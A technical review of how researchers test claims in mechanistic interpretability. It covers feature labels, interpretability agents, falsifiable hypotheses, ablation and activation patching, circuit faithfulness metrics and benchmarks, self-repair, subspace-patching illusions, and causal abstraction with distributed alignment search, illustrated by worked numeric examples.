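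Other gaps come from the replacement itself. Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled letters, and found that almost every node on the scrambled words was an unexplained error. The graphs also show only active features by default. Claude has features for "can't answer" that turn off when it recognises a name, and the graph omits them even when their inactivity determines the response.

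The follow-up experiments are less demanding than the Dallas example suggests. Ameisen and colleagues usually perturb whole groups of features, check only the direction of the effect, and report the range of layers where the effect was largest. Choosing the range after seeing the results makes it easier for a prediction to succeed. Lindsey and colleagues add that their way of intervening guarantees some agreement between graph and experiment, so they put most weight on changes in the model's actual answers. Anthropic has released its tools openly, so other groups can now try the method. The interpretability website Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

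### Labels and hypotheses written by machines

A language model can write the feature labels from passages that activate each feature. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from such labels but found human-written labels more reliable. They also found no automatic method that grouped the features well enough for their purposes.

Human labels can be wrong too. For addition, the team could check exactly when each feature was active across every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and they found that some labels they had based on ordinary text examples were wrong. They had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it was active when a number ending in 6 was added to a number ending in 9. Both labels fit 36 + 59. If the first label were right, the feature would also be active for 37 + 58, so checking that one extra example could have exposed the mistake. Few subjects allow such a complete check,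 and even a correct label of this kind describes only when a feature is active, not what the rest of the network does with it.

AI agents can also choose experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits. For each component, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses at a time, ran experiments and revised its ideas, making about 14 tool calls on average. Its explanations were competitive with the published human ones. But it did no better overall than a model that received one fixed batch of results and answered at once, and it appeared to have memorised the findings on at least one task. Agreement with a well-known paper is therefore weak evidence that an agent worked out the explanation itself.

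Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided that problem by using 84 small circuits whose roles they knew from the programs behind them. Their best-scoring model sorted 79% of components correctly into five broad categories. Describing in writing what each component did was harder, and the best model averaged 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses but then planned incomplete tests, wrote code that failed or left questions unresolved. Only 52% of GPT-5.4's code runs finished without an error.

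In both studies, the agent received the circuit, so it did not have to decide which parts belonged in it. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a more ambitious system that starts from a topic, forms its own hypotheses and tests them with a library of 32 interpretability methods. The system also checks that the reported results are reliable and come from completed experiments. These checks should catch invented numbers, but an experiment can be reliable even if almost any hypothesis would pass it.

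### Turning a label into a prediction

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, complained that the field relied too much on intuition, especially on pictures. A striking image can make people feel that they understand a network whether or not it represents the network correctly. One example is a neuron that responds to random static. A program that searches for the neuron's ideal image may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static. They also cite tests in which many pixel heat maps hardly changed when the testers replaced the network's trained weights with random ones.

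They propose stating hypotheses that a result could contradict, and illustrate this by rewriting one claim several times. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (DNN stands for deep neural network) can't fail because "foundation" is too vague to rule out any result. Predicting that such neurons exist is better, but finding some would show little about what they do. A causal version predicts that ablating these neurons will make the network less accurate.

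The strongest version specifies where the damage should appear. Ablating neurons that respond to curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. Leavitt and Morcos compare this with a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on combinations of neurons. If so, removing a curve direction spread across many neurons should do more damage than removing the single neurons. The results of these two experiments can then support one hypothesis over the other.

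The claim "this head tracks names" has the same weakness as the one about foundations. In the indirect-object circuit it is true of the name movers, which raise the right answer, and of the negative name movers, which lower it. Wang and colleagues made a narrower claim about the name movers, that they attend to the correct name and copy whatever they attend to. Several things should then follow:

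- The more a head attends to a name, the more it should raise that name's score. The correlation was above 0.81.
- Whichever name passes through the head's output weights, that name should be among the top five predictions. It was for more than 95% of names, compared with less than 20% for an average head.
- If the S-inhibition heads carry signals that mark "Mary" as the repeated name, the name movers should copy "John". When the researchers inserted such signals, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16.

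A negative name mover would fail the second test, so the narrower claim excludes something.

The whole algorithm also predicts behaviour. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time. It did so only 0.4% of the time when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit. The result also counts against a literal reading of the algorithm. A model that discarded every repeated name would have none left and could only guess, but this one was still right about three quarters of the time.

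Haklay and colleagues tested another label in this way. Earlier researchers had called one attention head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments did not consistently support the name. When the team checked 150 ordinary passages, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. It is hard to say whether that refutes the label, because nobody had stated how often a previous-token head should attend to the previous token.

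In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) rate current mechanistic hypotheses as weakly to moderately falsifiable, an improvement on the work that Leavitt and Morcos criticised. But they find that interventions on a proposed feature often change several behaviours at once, or work on one input and fail on a similar one. They think a claim can fail only if it has clear criteria for success and failure.

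### Thresholds fixed in advance

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set such criteria before analysing a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters. The network reads strings of brackets and reports, among other things, how many are still open and whether the string has been valid so far. McCann's account assigns a role to each part, such as a head that counts depth, and had to meet four thresholds:

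- **Behaviour:** the average divergence between the account's answers and the network's output probabilities had to be below 0.0001.
- **Weights:** the mean squared error between the account's weights and the network's had to be below 0.001, after adjusting for differences that don't affect the computation, such as the order of the neurons.
- **Causes:** the predicted effects of patching single components had to correlate with the measured effects at above 0.99.
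- **Importance:** the predicted losses from ablating single components had to meet the same standard.

When the account gives one definite answer, the divergence is −ln q, where q is the probability that the network assigns to that answer. The threshold therefore requires a probability of about 99.99%. The network's divergence was 0.000174, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 99.98%, and McCann recorded a failure instead of relaxing the threshold. The test can detect larger errors, since the divergence rose nearly a thousandfold when McCann altered a copy of the network so that it confused neighbouring depths.

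Even a pass would have shown little about the mechanism, since any algorithm that gives the same answers would get the same score. The network passed the other three tests, but McCann acknowledges that it could not have failed them. The account was built from the network's own weights, so the difference between their weights was zero. McCann originally planned to get the causal predictions from attribution patching, a quick estimate based on how steeply the output changes with each activation. Across five trained networks, the correlation between those predictions and the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59. McCann then switched to integrated gradients, which add up the slopes from a component's average activation to its actual one. That sum is mathematically equal to the ablation effect it is supposed to predict. Fixing a threshold in advance offers little protection if researchers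 can later change what they compare with it.

The tests became informative when McCann applied the account of one network to four others, trained from different random starting points but with the same input and output weights. Three of the four met the behavioural threshold, but none met the other thresholds. The errors in the weights were at least 264 times the limit, and the correlations for component effects were between 0.52 and 0.69. The tests of causes and importance were the same measurement here. These results ruled out the idea that networks with nearly identical behaviour must rely on matching components to the same degree. Without a threshold, a researcher could easily have described a correlation of 0.69 as good agreement.

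The failures led McCann to hypothesize that separately trained networks represent similar information in rotated coordinates. McCann tested this on nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, that differed in their random starting points. In the later layers, a sparse autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed the activations of another worse than a constant guess would have. Applying a single rotation for each pair of copies at each layer removed most of the added error. But no rotation that McCann tried brought the weights of the small bracket networks under the original threshold.

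## Testing whether the proposed parts matter

A hypothesis that certain parts of a network produce a behaviour implies that changing those parts will change the behaviour. Ablation and activation patching test this by rerunning the network with some activations overwritten. The experimenter decides which activations to overwrite, what to replace them with and how to score the output, and each decision can alter the result.

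### Ablation and patching step by step

Let m be a score for the model's output on a prompt, such as the logit difference. To ablate a part k, a researcher runs the model on a prompt x and records m(x), then runs it again on the same prompt. When the model reaches k, the researcher replaces k's activation aₖ with some value c and lets the later layers continue from there:

effect of ablating k = m(x) − m(x, with aₖ = c)

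The value c can be zero, the part's average over many prompts, or its activation on a different prompt, which researchers call resampling.

Activation patching compares two prompts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. For the sentence behind the indirect-object circuit, they could be:

1. A clean run on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", in which the researcher saves the activations.
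2. A corrupted run on the same sentence with the second "John" changed to "Mary", so that the right answer is now "John".
3. A patched run on the corrupted sentence, in which one part gets back its activation from the clean run.

The patched part's importance is the share of the lost score that it recovers:

share recovered = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

Suppose that m, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", is 3.0 on the clean run, −1.0 on the corrupted run and 1.8 on the run with one attention head patched. The share recovered is (1.8 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 2.8 / 4.0, or 70%. Later parts pass on the effects of earlier ones, so the shares of all the parts can add up to far more than 100%, and the other parts don't necessarily account for the remaining 30%.

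### How the same head gets different scores

The 70% figure depends on the metric. If the two names are the only possible answers, logit differences of 3.0, −1.0 and 1.8 correspond to probabilities for "Mary" of about 95%, 27% and 86%, so the head recovers 86% of the lost probability. It recovers 100% of the lost accuracy, because "Mary" is again the more likely name. A weaker head that raised the logit difference only to −0.2 would recover 20% of the lost logit difference but none of the lost accuracy.

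Probability can also hide parts that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the corrupted run gave the original answer an average probability of 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. Measuring probability revealed only one of the two negative name movers, while measuring the logit difference revealed both. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a weakness of the logit difference. The corrupted run favours the wrong answer, so a patch that just damages the model can lower that answer's score and look like a recovery. The paper recommends computing several metrics and checking each answer's score separately.

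A different corruption can reduce the 70% to zero. Suppose the head is an S-inhibition head, which makes the name movers attend less to "John", and the corrupted sentence replaces all three names with Alice, Bob and Carol. Restoring the head can't bring back "Mary", because the corrupted sentence contains no "Mary" to copy. Zhang and Nanda saw a similar dependence in GPT-2 small. They detected at most one of the three name movers when they corrupted only the second "John", but nearly every version of the method found all three when they corrupted the other two names instead.

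Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key words, as Meng and colleagues did in an influential study that located factual recall in the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL. When Zhang and Nanda instead swapped the subject for a similar one (the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower), the peak effect in those layers was two to five times lower. They suspect that noise disrupts the model's internal mechanisms as well as removing the information. On clean sentences, 58% of the name movers' attention went to the right name, but under noise it was split almost evenly between the two names. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words wherever possible.

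The value used in an ablation matters just as much. Suppose a head writes the same signal on every sentence of this kind, indicating that a name should come next, and the name movers depend on that signal. Setting the head's output to zero might cut the logit difference from 3.0 to 0.5. Replacing the output with its average would leave the difference at 3.0, because the average is the signal. Both results are correct, because setting the output to zero tests whether the model needs the head to complete the sentence, while using the average tests whether the head helps choose between the names.

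### Redundant parts

Heimersheim and Nanda compare two simple arrangements of parts to logic gates. In an OR gate either of two heads, A and B, is enough for the right answer, and in an AND gate the model needs both. With the same logit differences as before, 3.0 for success and −1.0 for failure, the experiments come out as follows:

| Experiment | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run, corrupt A only | 3.0 | −1.0 |
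| Clean run, corrupt B only | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Clean run, corrupt both | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Corrupted run, restore A only | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Corrupted run, restore both | 3.0 | 3.0 |

A researcher who removes one head at a time from the OR gate will conclude that neither matters, although the model fails when both are removed. Restoring one head at a time would show that both matter. In the AND gate, the researcher can identify both heads by corrupting them one at a time, but not by restoring them one at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda say that corrupting a part in a clean run tests whether it is necessary, while restoring a part in a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. A part can be necessary without being sufficient, or the reverse, so a list of important parts based on only one kind of experiment can have large gaps.

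### Three criteria for a circuit

To test a whole circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging the indirect-object circuit. Let F be the average score on the task, M the whole model, C the circuit, and C∖K the circuit without a set of parts K.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit does about as well as the model.
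- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit, so the circuit and the model respond alike to the same damage.
- Minimality: for every part v in the circuit, there is some set K of other parts for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, so v makes a difference at least once.

Checking completeness in full means testing every subset of a circuit's heads, which is impractical for a circuit of 26 heads because it has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues instead tested random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets found by a step-by-step search for the largest discrepancy.

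Researchers now often report faithfulness as a percentage. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent living things, uses a formula of the same form as the one for patching and keeps the smallest circuit that reaches 85%. If a model scores 3.0, the corrupted run scores −1.0 and a circuit scores 2.4, the circuit recovers 3.4 of the 4.0 points between the corrupted run and the model. That is exactly 85%, so the circuit qualifies. Dividing the circuit's score by the model's would give 80%, and the circuit would fail.

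All three definitions have counterexamples. For faithfulness, suppose that helpful heads add 6 to the logit difference and harmful heads subtract 3, so the full model scores 3. A circuit with half the helpful contribution and none of the harmful heads also scores 3, so it looks perfectly faithful. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. Comparing the full output distributions is a partial remedy. It penalises departures in either direction, but it also picks up differences unrelated to the task.

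Niels and Iván, in a post on the forum LessWrong, gave counterexamples to the other two. Their counterexample to completeness is a model in which part A does one half of a task and part B₁ does the other half, while B₂ takes over if B₁ fails. The circuit {A, B₁} contains everything the model normally uses, but it isn't complete, because removing B₁ breaks the circuit but not the full model. A complete circuit must therefore include every backup. Such a circuit describes what the model can do after damage as well as what it ordinarily does, though one could defend that choice.

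To show a problem with the minimality test, they imagine a circuit with three parts: A, which does the task alone, one that always adds 1, and one that always subtracts 1. Removing any single part ruins the output, so the circuit counts as minimal, and it is also faithful and complete. But A alone is faithful and complete too, because the other two parts cancel out. If a researcher had described the cancelling pair as one unit, the larger circuit would have failed the minimality test. The result therefore depends on how finely the researcher divides the network, and a proper test would have to remove groups of parts as well as single ones.

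### Statistical tests on six published circuits

A score such as 87% is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three similar criteria into statistical tests. For equivalence, they test whether the circuit and the model outscore each other about equally often across prompts. For independence, they remove the circuit and test whether the remaining network's scores are statistically unrelated to the whole model's, as they should be if nothing relevant is left. For minimality, they add a random path to the circuit, assume that it is useless, and test whether each of the circuit's own connections matters more than connections on such paths.

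One study tested six circuits. Two are in tiny transformers compiled directly from a program, so the correct circuits are known. Researchers had already found the other four in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence (compiled) | pass | pass | pass |
| Proportion of x's in a text (compiled) | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction, continuing a repeated pattern | fail | pass | pass |
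| Docstring, naming the next variable in Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than, ending a period in a later year than it began | fail | fail | fail |

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores by how much, so a circuit that scored slightly below the model on every prompt would fail. This makes the failures weaker evidence against the circuits. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also limited evidence for a circuit, because it means only that the test detected no discrepancy, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss one.

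Comparisons with random circuits were more favourable. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. They are therefore not arbitrary pieces of the network, but Shi and colleagues could still remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, without losing much faithfulness. They also found that when they replaced the removed activations with ones from a similar prompt, removing either circuit could do more harm than removing the entire model. This makes it hard to treat the damage from removing a part as a direct measure of its importance.

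### How fragile faithfulness scores are

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind every such score:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate parts, connections or whole paths
- what value to put in their place
- at which positions in the text to do it
- whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it
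- whether to change the circuit or everything else

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same choices.

The indirect-object circuit originally recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues got lower scores when they replaced averages with resampled activations, and lower again when they ablated at every position in the text. When they ablated connections instead of whole heads, the median rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger logit advantage than the full model did. That result is awkward because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections, so ablating connections tests their hypothesis most directly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns of the opposite error, in which a test overrates a circuit because it keeps every outgoing connection of a chosen part and so lets the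 part use routes that the hypothesis leaves out.

The score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%, even though the circuit matched the model on neither prompt. Computing each percentage first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. For the real circuit, the middle half of the prompts' scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores that large can arise when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases alongside the average.

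In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, the compiled transformer that reports the proportion of x's, one connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zeroing the connection breaks the program, but swapping in its value from another input changes nothing. Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the true circuit but searched for the circuit with methods based on swapping, so the methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the true circuit and to search for it, all three search methods recovered it perfectly. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task, so a set of prompts alone doesn't determine which circuit is best.

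### What the benchmarks found

If each paper chooses its own ablation, its scores say little about whether its method is better than anyone else's. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, fixed the tasks, the corrupted prompts and the formula. With N for the whole network and ∅ for the network with everything ablated, faithfulness is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

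They also stopped judging methods by a single circuit. Each method produces circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections upwards, and the benchmark calculates two areas from the curve of f against size. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve and rewards finding parts that help. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalises circuits that do better than the model as well as those that do worse.

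On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, random circuits had a distance of 0.75, and several methods reached 0.03 or lower. The best method overall was a fast approximation to patching, which estimates each connection's effect from the slope of the output at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. Patching every connection exactly was not reliably better. It had the lowest distance on GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but its distance on Qwen-2.5 was 0.49, compared with 0.02 for the approximation. Mueller and colleagues had used fewer examples for the exact method because it is slow. They add that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together, as with the OR gate.

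The benchmark makes comparisons fairer, but it can't show which ablation is right. It evaluates circuits by swapping in activations from a corrupted prompt, and circuits found using the same kind of swap did best, as Mueller and colleagues expected.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a later community competition that used the benchmark. One team averaged the scores of several search methods. Another discarded connections that appeared to help on one sample of prompts and hurt on another. Both approaches improved on the earlier methods in several cases, though the best-studied task left little room for improvement. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, however, the method that discarded connections did worse than the simplest earlier approximation, with a distance of 0.45 rather than 0.09.

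Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, question the score used to compare such methods. For pairs of equal-sized circuits, they measured each circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely its output probabilities matched the model's. They then tested, on new prompts, how often each circuit gave the model's own answer (or, for the greater-than task, a valid year). Among circuits from four automatic methods, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts in 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

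Part of that disagreement is harmless, because a circuit can have closer probabilities overall and still get more top answers wrong. But the disagreement grew when Geng and colleagues replaced activations with zeros. For edited versions of the greater-than circuit, the share of wrong preferences rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the preferred circuits did about 26 percentage points worse on average. Geng and colleagues attribute this to ablating the rest of the network, which gives the remaining parts inputs they would not normally receive. A circuit can then score better because it copes with those inputs. When the researchers restored selected normal signals in 100 persistent cases they had chosen, the preference reversed in 96. However, their own reference measure isn't neutral, because it also runs each circuit with the rest of the network resampled.

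Most of these authors recommend testing a circuit in several ways. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) scores circuits on six criteria, including whether repeating the search on resampled data finds the same circuit.

### Self-repair

Some interventions give misleading results because later parts of the network compensate for the loss of an earlier one. This is called self-repair, and the backup name movers do it in the indirect-object circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work by McGrath and colleagues in which later parts restored about 70% of a lost contribution. If a head adds 2.0 to a logit difference of 3.0, removing it should leave 1.0. With that much compensation, the later parts add back 1.4. The difference then falls only to 2.4, so the head appears to contribute 0.6.

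Researchers can check for this by comparing the head's direct contribution with the effect of ablating it. Because the residual stream is a sum, they can estimate from a run without ablation how much the head's output directly favours "Mary" over "John". If ablation has a much smaller effect than this estimate, something later has probably compensated. That could be a dedicated backup, but it could also be the rescaling that transformers apply to the residual stream before using it, since removing one contribution can make the others count for more.

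Self-repair complicates both the criteria and the measurements. A head is not strictly necessary if the model can perform well without it, but it may still produce most of the behavior when the model runs unmodified. An ablation alone measures how well the model performs without the head, but researchers often want to know how much the head contributes when it is present.

### Waking a dormant pathway

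Patching can also make a part look important when the network does not use it. The danger is greatest in subspace patching, which changes an activation along one direction and leaves the rest alone. If a is the current activation, b the activation from another prompt and v a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

a′ = a + ((b − a)·v) v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can go wrong. A network with three hidden neurons illustrates the problem. For an input x, the neurons are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The output doesn't depend on h₁, and h₂ is always 0, so x affects the output only through h₃.

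Suppose we run the network on x = 1, which gives the activations (1, 0, 1), and patch from x = 5, which gives (5, 0, 5), along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The formula adds 2 to each of those two neurons and produces (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5. The patch appears to succeed completely even though it never changed h₃. It used the difference in h₁, which has no effect on the output, to push h₂ to a value it never takes in normal operation. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone would not have changed the output.

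Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction inside an MLP layer so that patching along it would change the model's answer on the indirect-object task, and it did. Much of the effect disappeared when they removed the component of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output. Such components are common because the layer has four times as many neurons as its output has dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the neurons' activation space don't affect the output. They did not reject subspace patching altogether, and they described a successful case on the same task, at a location where earlier circuit analysis had shown that the model carries the relevant information.

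In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it too. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

A smaller network illustrates the objection to the definition. Suppose h₁ = x, h₂ = x, and the output is h₁ − h₂, which is always zero. Patching h₁ from 1 to 5 while h₂ stays at 1 changes the output from 0 to 4. By the definition this is an illusion, because h₁ − h₂, the only combination that affects the output, never varies in normal operation. But it is still accurate to say that h₁ carries x and pushes the output up, and that h₂ cancels this push. Real models also contain opposing parts, such as negative name movers.

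The dispute was about what it means for a network to use a direction. For Makelov and colleagues, the direction has to work through a pathway that carries the information when nobody intervenes. Wu and colleagues would accept explanations that fail this condition, as long as the direction plays the right causal role under intervention. Their objection shows that the definition can't be used to reject explanations automatically, but it doesn't justify the three-neuron patch, where h₂ carries no information about x. A successful patch along a trained direction therefore needs further checks, such as whether the patched activations stay within the network's normal range and whether the effect holds on unfamiliar prompts.

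### From mattering to doing

Even a sound patching result doesn't establish what a part does. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together and promotes "Prize". Restoring that neuron alone in a corrupted run fully recovers the answer, because its saved activation already contains the results of the earlier steps. A researcher who saw only this result might think the neuron finds the word "Nobel", when the attention head does that.

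Different arrangements can also give identical results under ordinary patching. Part A may affect the output only through part B, or it may affect the output directly while B receives A's signal and amplifies it. Path patching along A's direct route to the output can distinguish these cases.

Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation a part is supposed to perform and predicting which later quantities an intervention should and should not change. For example, the head that recovered 70% of the logit difference might signal to the name movers which name to avoid. The signal could identify the name itself ("avoid John") or its position ("avoid the second name"). Either hypothesis would explain the 70%. To separate them, a researcher can save the head's activation on "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where "John" comes first, and insert it into the original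 sentence, where "Mary" comes first. If the signal identifies the name, the model should still answer "Mary". If it identifies the position, it now means "avoid the first name", and the answer should move towards "John".

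## Testing whether the network runs the proposed algorithm

Patching an activation from another sentence can show whether one attention head signals a name or a position. Researchers can test a whole algorithm similarly, by changing one of its steps and making the matching change inside the network. If the algorithm and the network give the same answer after every such pair of changes, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

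### Matching swaps

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. It might use this algorithm:

1. S = x + y
2. Output = S + z

This is a simple causal model, meaning a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one from earlier ones. To intervene on S, a researcher ignores its rule and sets its value directly. The hypothesis also needs a mapping from the algorithm's variables to parts of the network. Here the mapping assigns S to some location L, such as a group of neurons in one layer. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every allowed intervention i,

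τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates an intervention on the network into the matching one on the algorithm. On its own, this equation does not say where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. Researchers therefore usually add the condition that each variable has its own separate part of the network.

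Most studies use interchange interventions, which copy a value from a run on one real input (the source) into a run on another (the base). For example, if the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 7), the algorithm computes S as 1 + 2 = 3 on the base and 4 + 5 = 9 on the source. Replacing 3 with 9 in the base run changes the algorithm's output to 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then runs the network on the base, replaces the activation at L with the one from the source run, and checks whether the network also outputs 12. If L stores y + z instead, the output will be 1 + 12 = 13.

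The choice of source matters, as the predictions for other sources show:

| What L stores | Source (4, 5, 7) | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 6, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing the output depends on | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| x + y | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| y + z | 13 | 12 | 15 |
| x + z | 13 | 12 | 14 |
| x + y + z | 16 | 15 | 18 |

Geiger and colleagues use the source (4, 5, 6) as their illustration, but it can't separate any of the three pairwise sums. The source (4, 5, 7) can't separate the last two sums. A full test would cover every pair of inputs.

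A single mismatch refutes an exact match, and trained networks rarely match any simple algorithm exactly. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps on which the two agree. For a set D of base and source pairs (b, s), it is

IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[N(b, with L from s) = A(b, with S from s)]

N is the network's answer, A is the algorithm's, and the bracket is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The score needs a baseline because, even for a location with no effect on the output, the two answers still match whenever the algorithm predicts no change. If the three numbers are chosen at random from 1 to 10, two inputs have the same x + y about 7% of the time, so such a location would score about 7%. For a yes-or-no variable with both values equally common, it would score 50%.

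Even a result of 100% would not show that the network has added x and y by the time it reaches L. If L holds x and y separately, copying both from the source also produces 12. To check for this, researchers can try to swap x alone. If swapping some part of L produces 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, L still holds the separate numbers.

### Learning the mapping

Early studies tried out groups of neurons as candidate locations. That search can miss a variable that the network represents as a direction across many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two neurons. The network should answer "true" only if both inputs are 1:

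- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
- output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, where a positive number means "true"

The network gets all four cases right. Suppose a researcher guesses that h₁ stores the first input. To test this, the researcher runs the network on the base input (0, 1) but replaces h₁ with its value from the source input (1, 1). If the guess is right, the network should now output "true", as the algorithm does when both inputs are 1. But h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, and the output is −0.26, which means "false".

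The proposed algorithm is right, but the guess about its location is wrong. The weights have rotated the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron's activation depends on both. If the researcher rotates the activations back, swaps the first coordinate and restores the rotation, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28. The output is then 0.08, or "true".

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation automatically:

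1. Choose a layer and a number k of perpendicular directions, v₁ to vₖ, to represent the variable.
2. Take a base and a source, and calculate the algorithm's answer after the swap.
3. Make the swap in the network by subspace patching along all the chosen directions at once.
4. Run the remaining layers and measure how far the network's output is from the algorithm's answer.
5. Adjust the directions by gradient descent to reduce that error, leaving the network's own weights alone, and repeat with other pairs.

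Researchers then calculate the IIA on pairs they did not use for training. In the original method they choose k by hand, but the version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns k too.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues reached 100% IIA with DAS on two tasks, but trying to break the variables down further revealed a difference that the scores did not show. The first task was to decide whether two pairs of objects match in the same way: (w = x) = (y = z). The network had variables for "w equals x" and "y equals z", and the team could not break these down into representations of the separate objects. In the second task, a language model judged whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "mammal" in place of "dog". The proposed variable, whether the first word implies the second, did break down into the identities of the two words, so the network had stored those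 identities at that point rather than the judgement itself.

A low score also has limits, because it is evidence only against a particular combination of algorithm, layer and type of mapping. The network may still run the algorithm in another layer or represent its variables in a way that no rotation can isolate. The search may also have failed to find a good rotation.

### When only some swaps work

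Most real results fall between chance and 100%. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask how to interpret a score of 70%. The proposed algorithm could be mostly right, or it could be completely misleading because the network does something else.

Researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, x, y and z, and used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for each possible intermediate value in each of its 12 layers. Up to layer 4, they could swap x, y and z separately, so the model had not yet added anything. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In between, every partial sum scored below 100%, and x + y scored higher than the other pairs. They attribute this to the order of the text, since information about x is available to the model at y's position, but information about z is not.

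The algorithm that computes x + y + z in one step had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% in every layer, including the early ones where the numbers were still separate. It passes because it has no intermediate steps to test. A perfect IIA is therefore impressive only if the algorithm has intermediate steps that could have failed.

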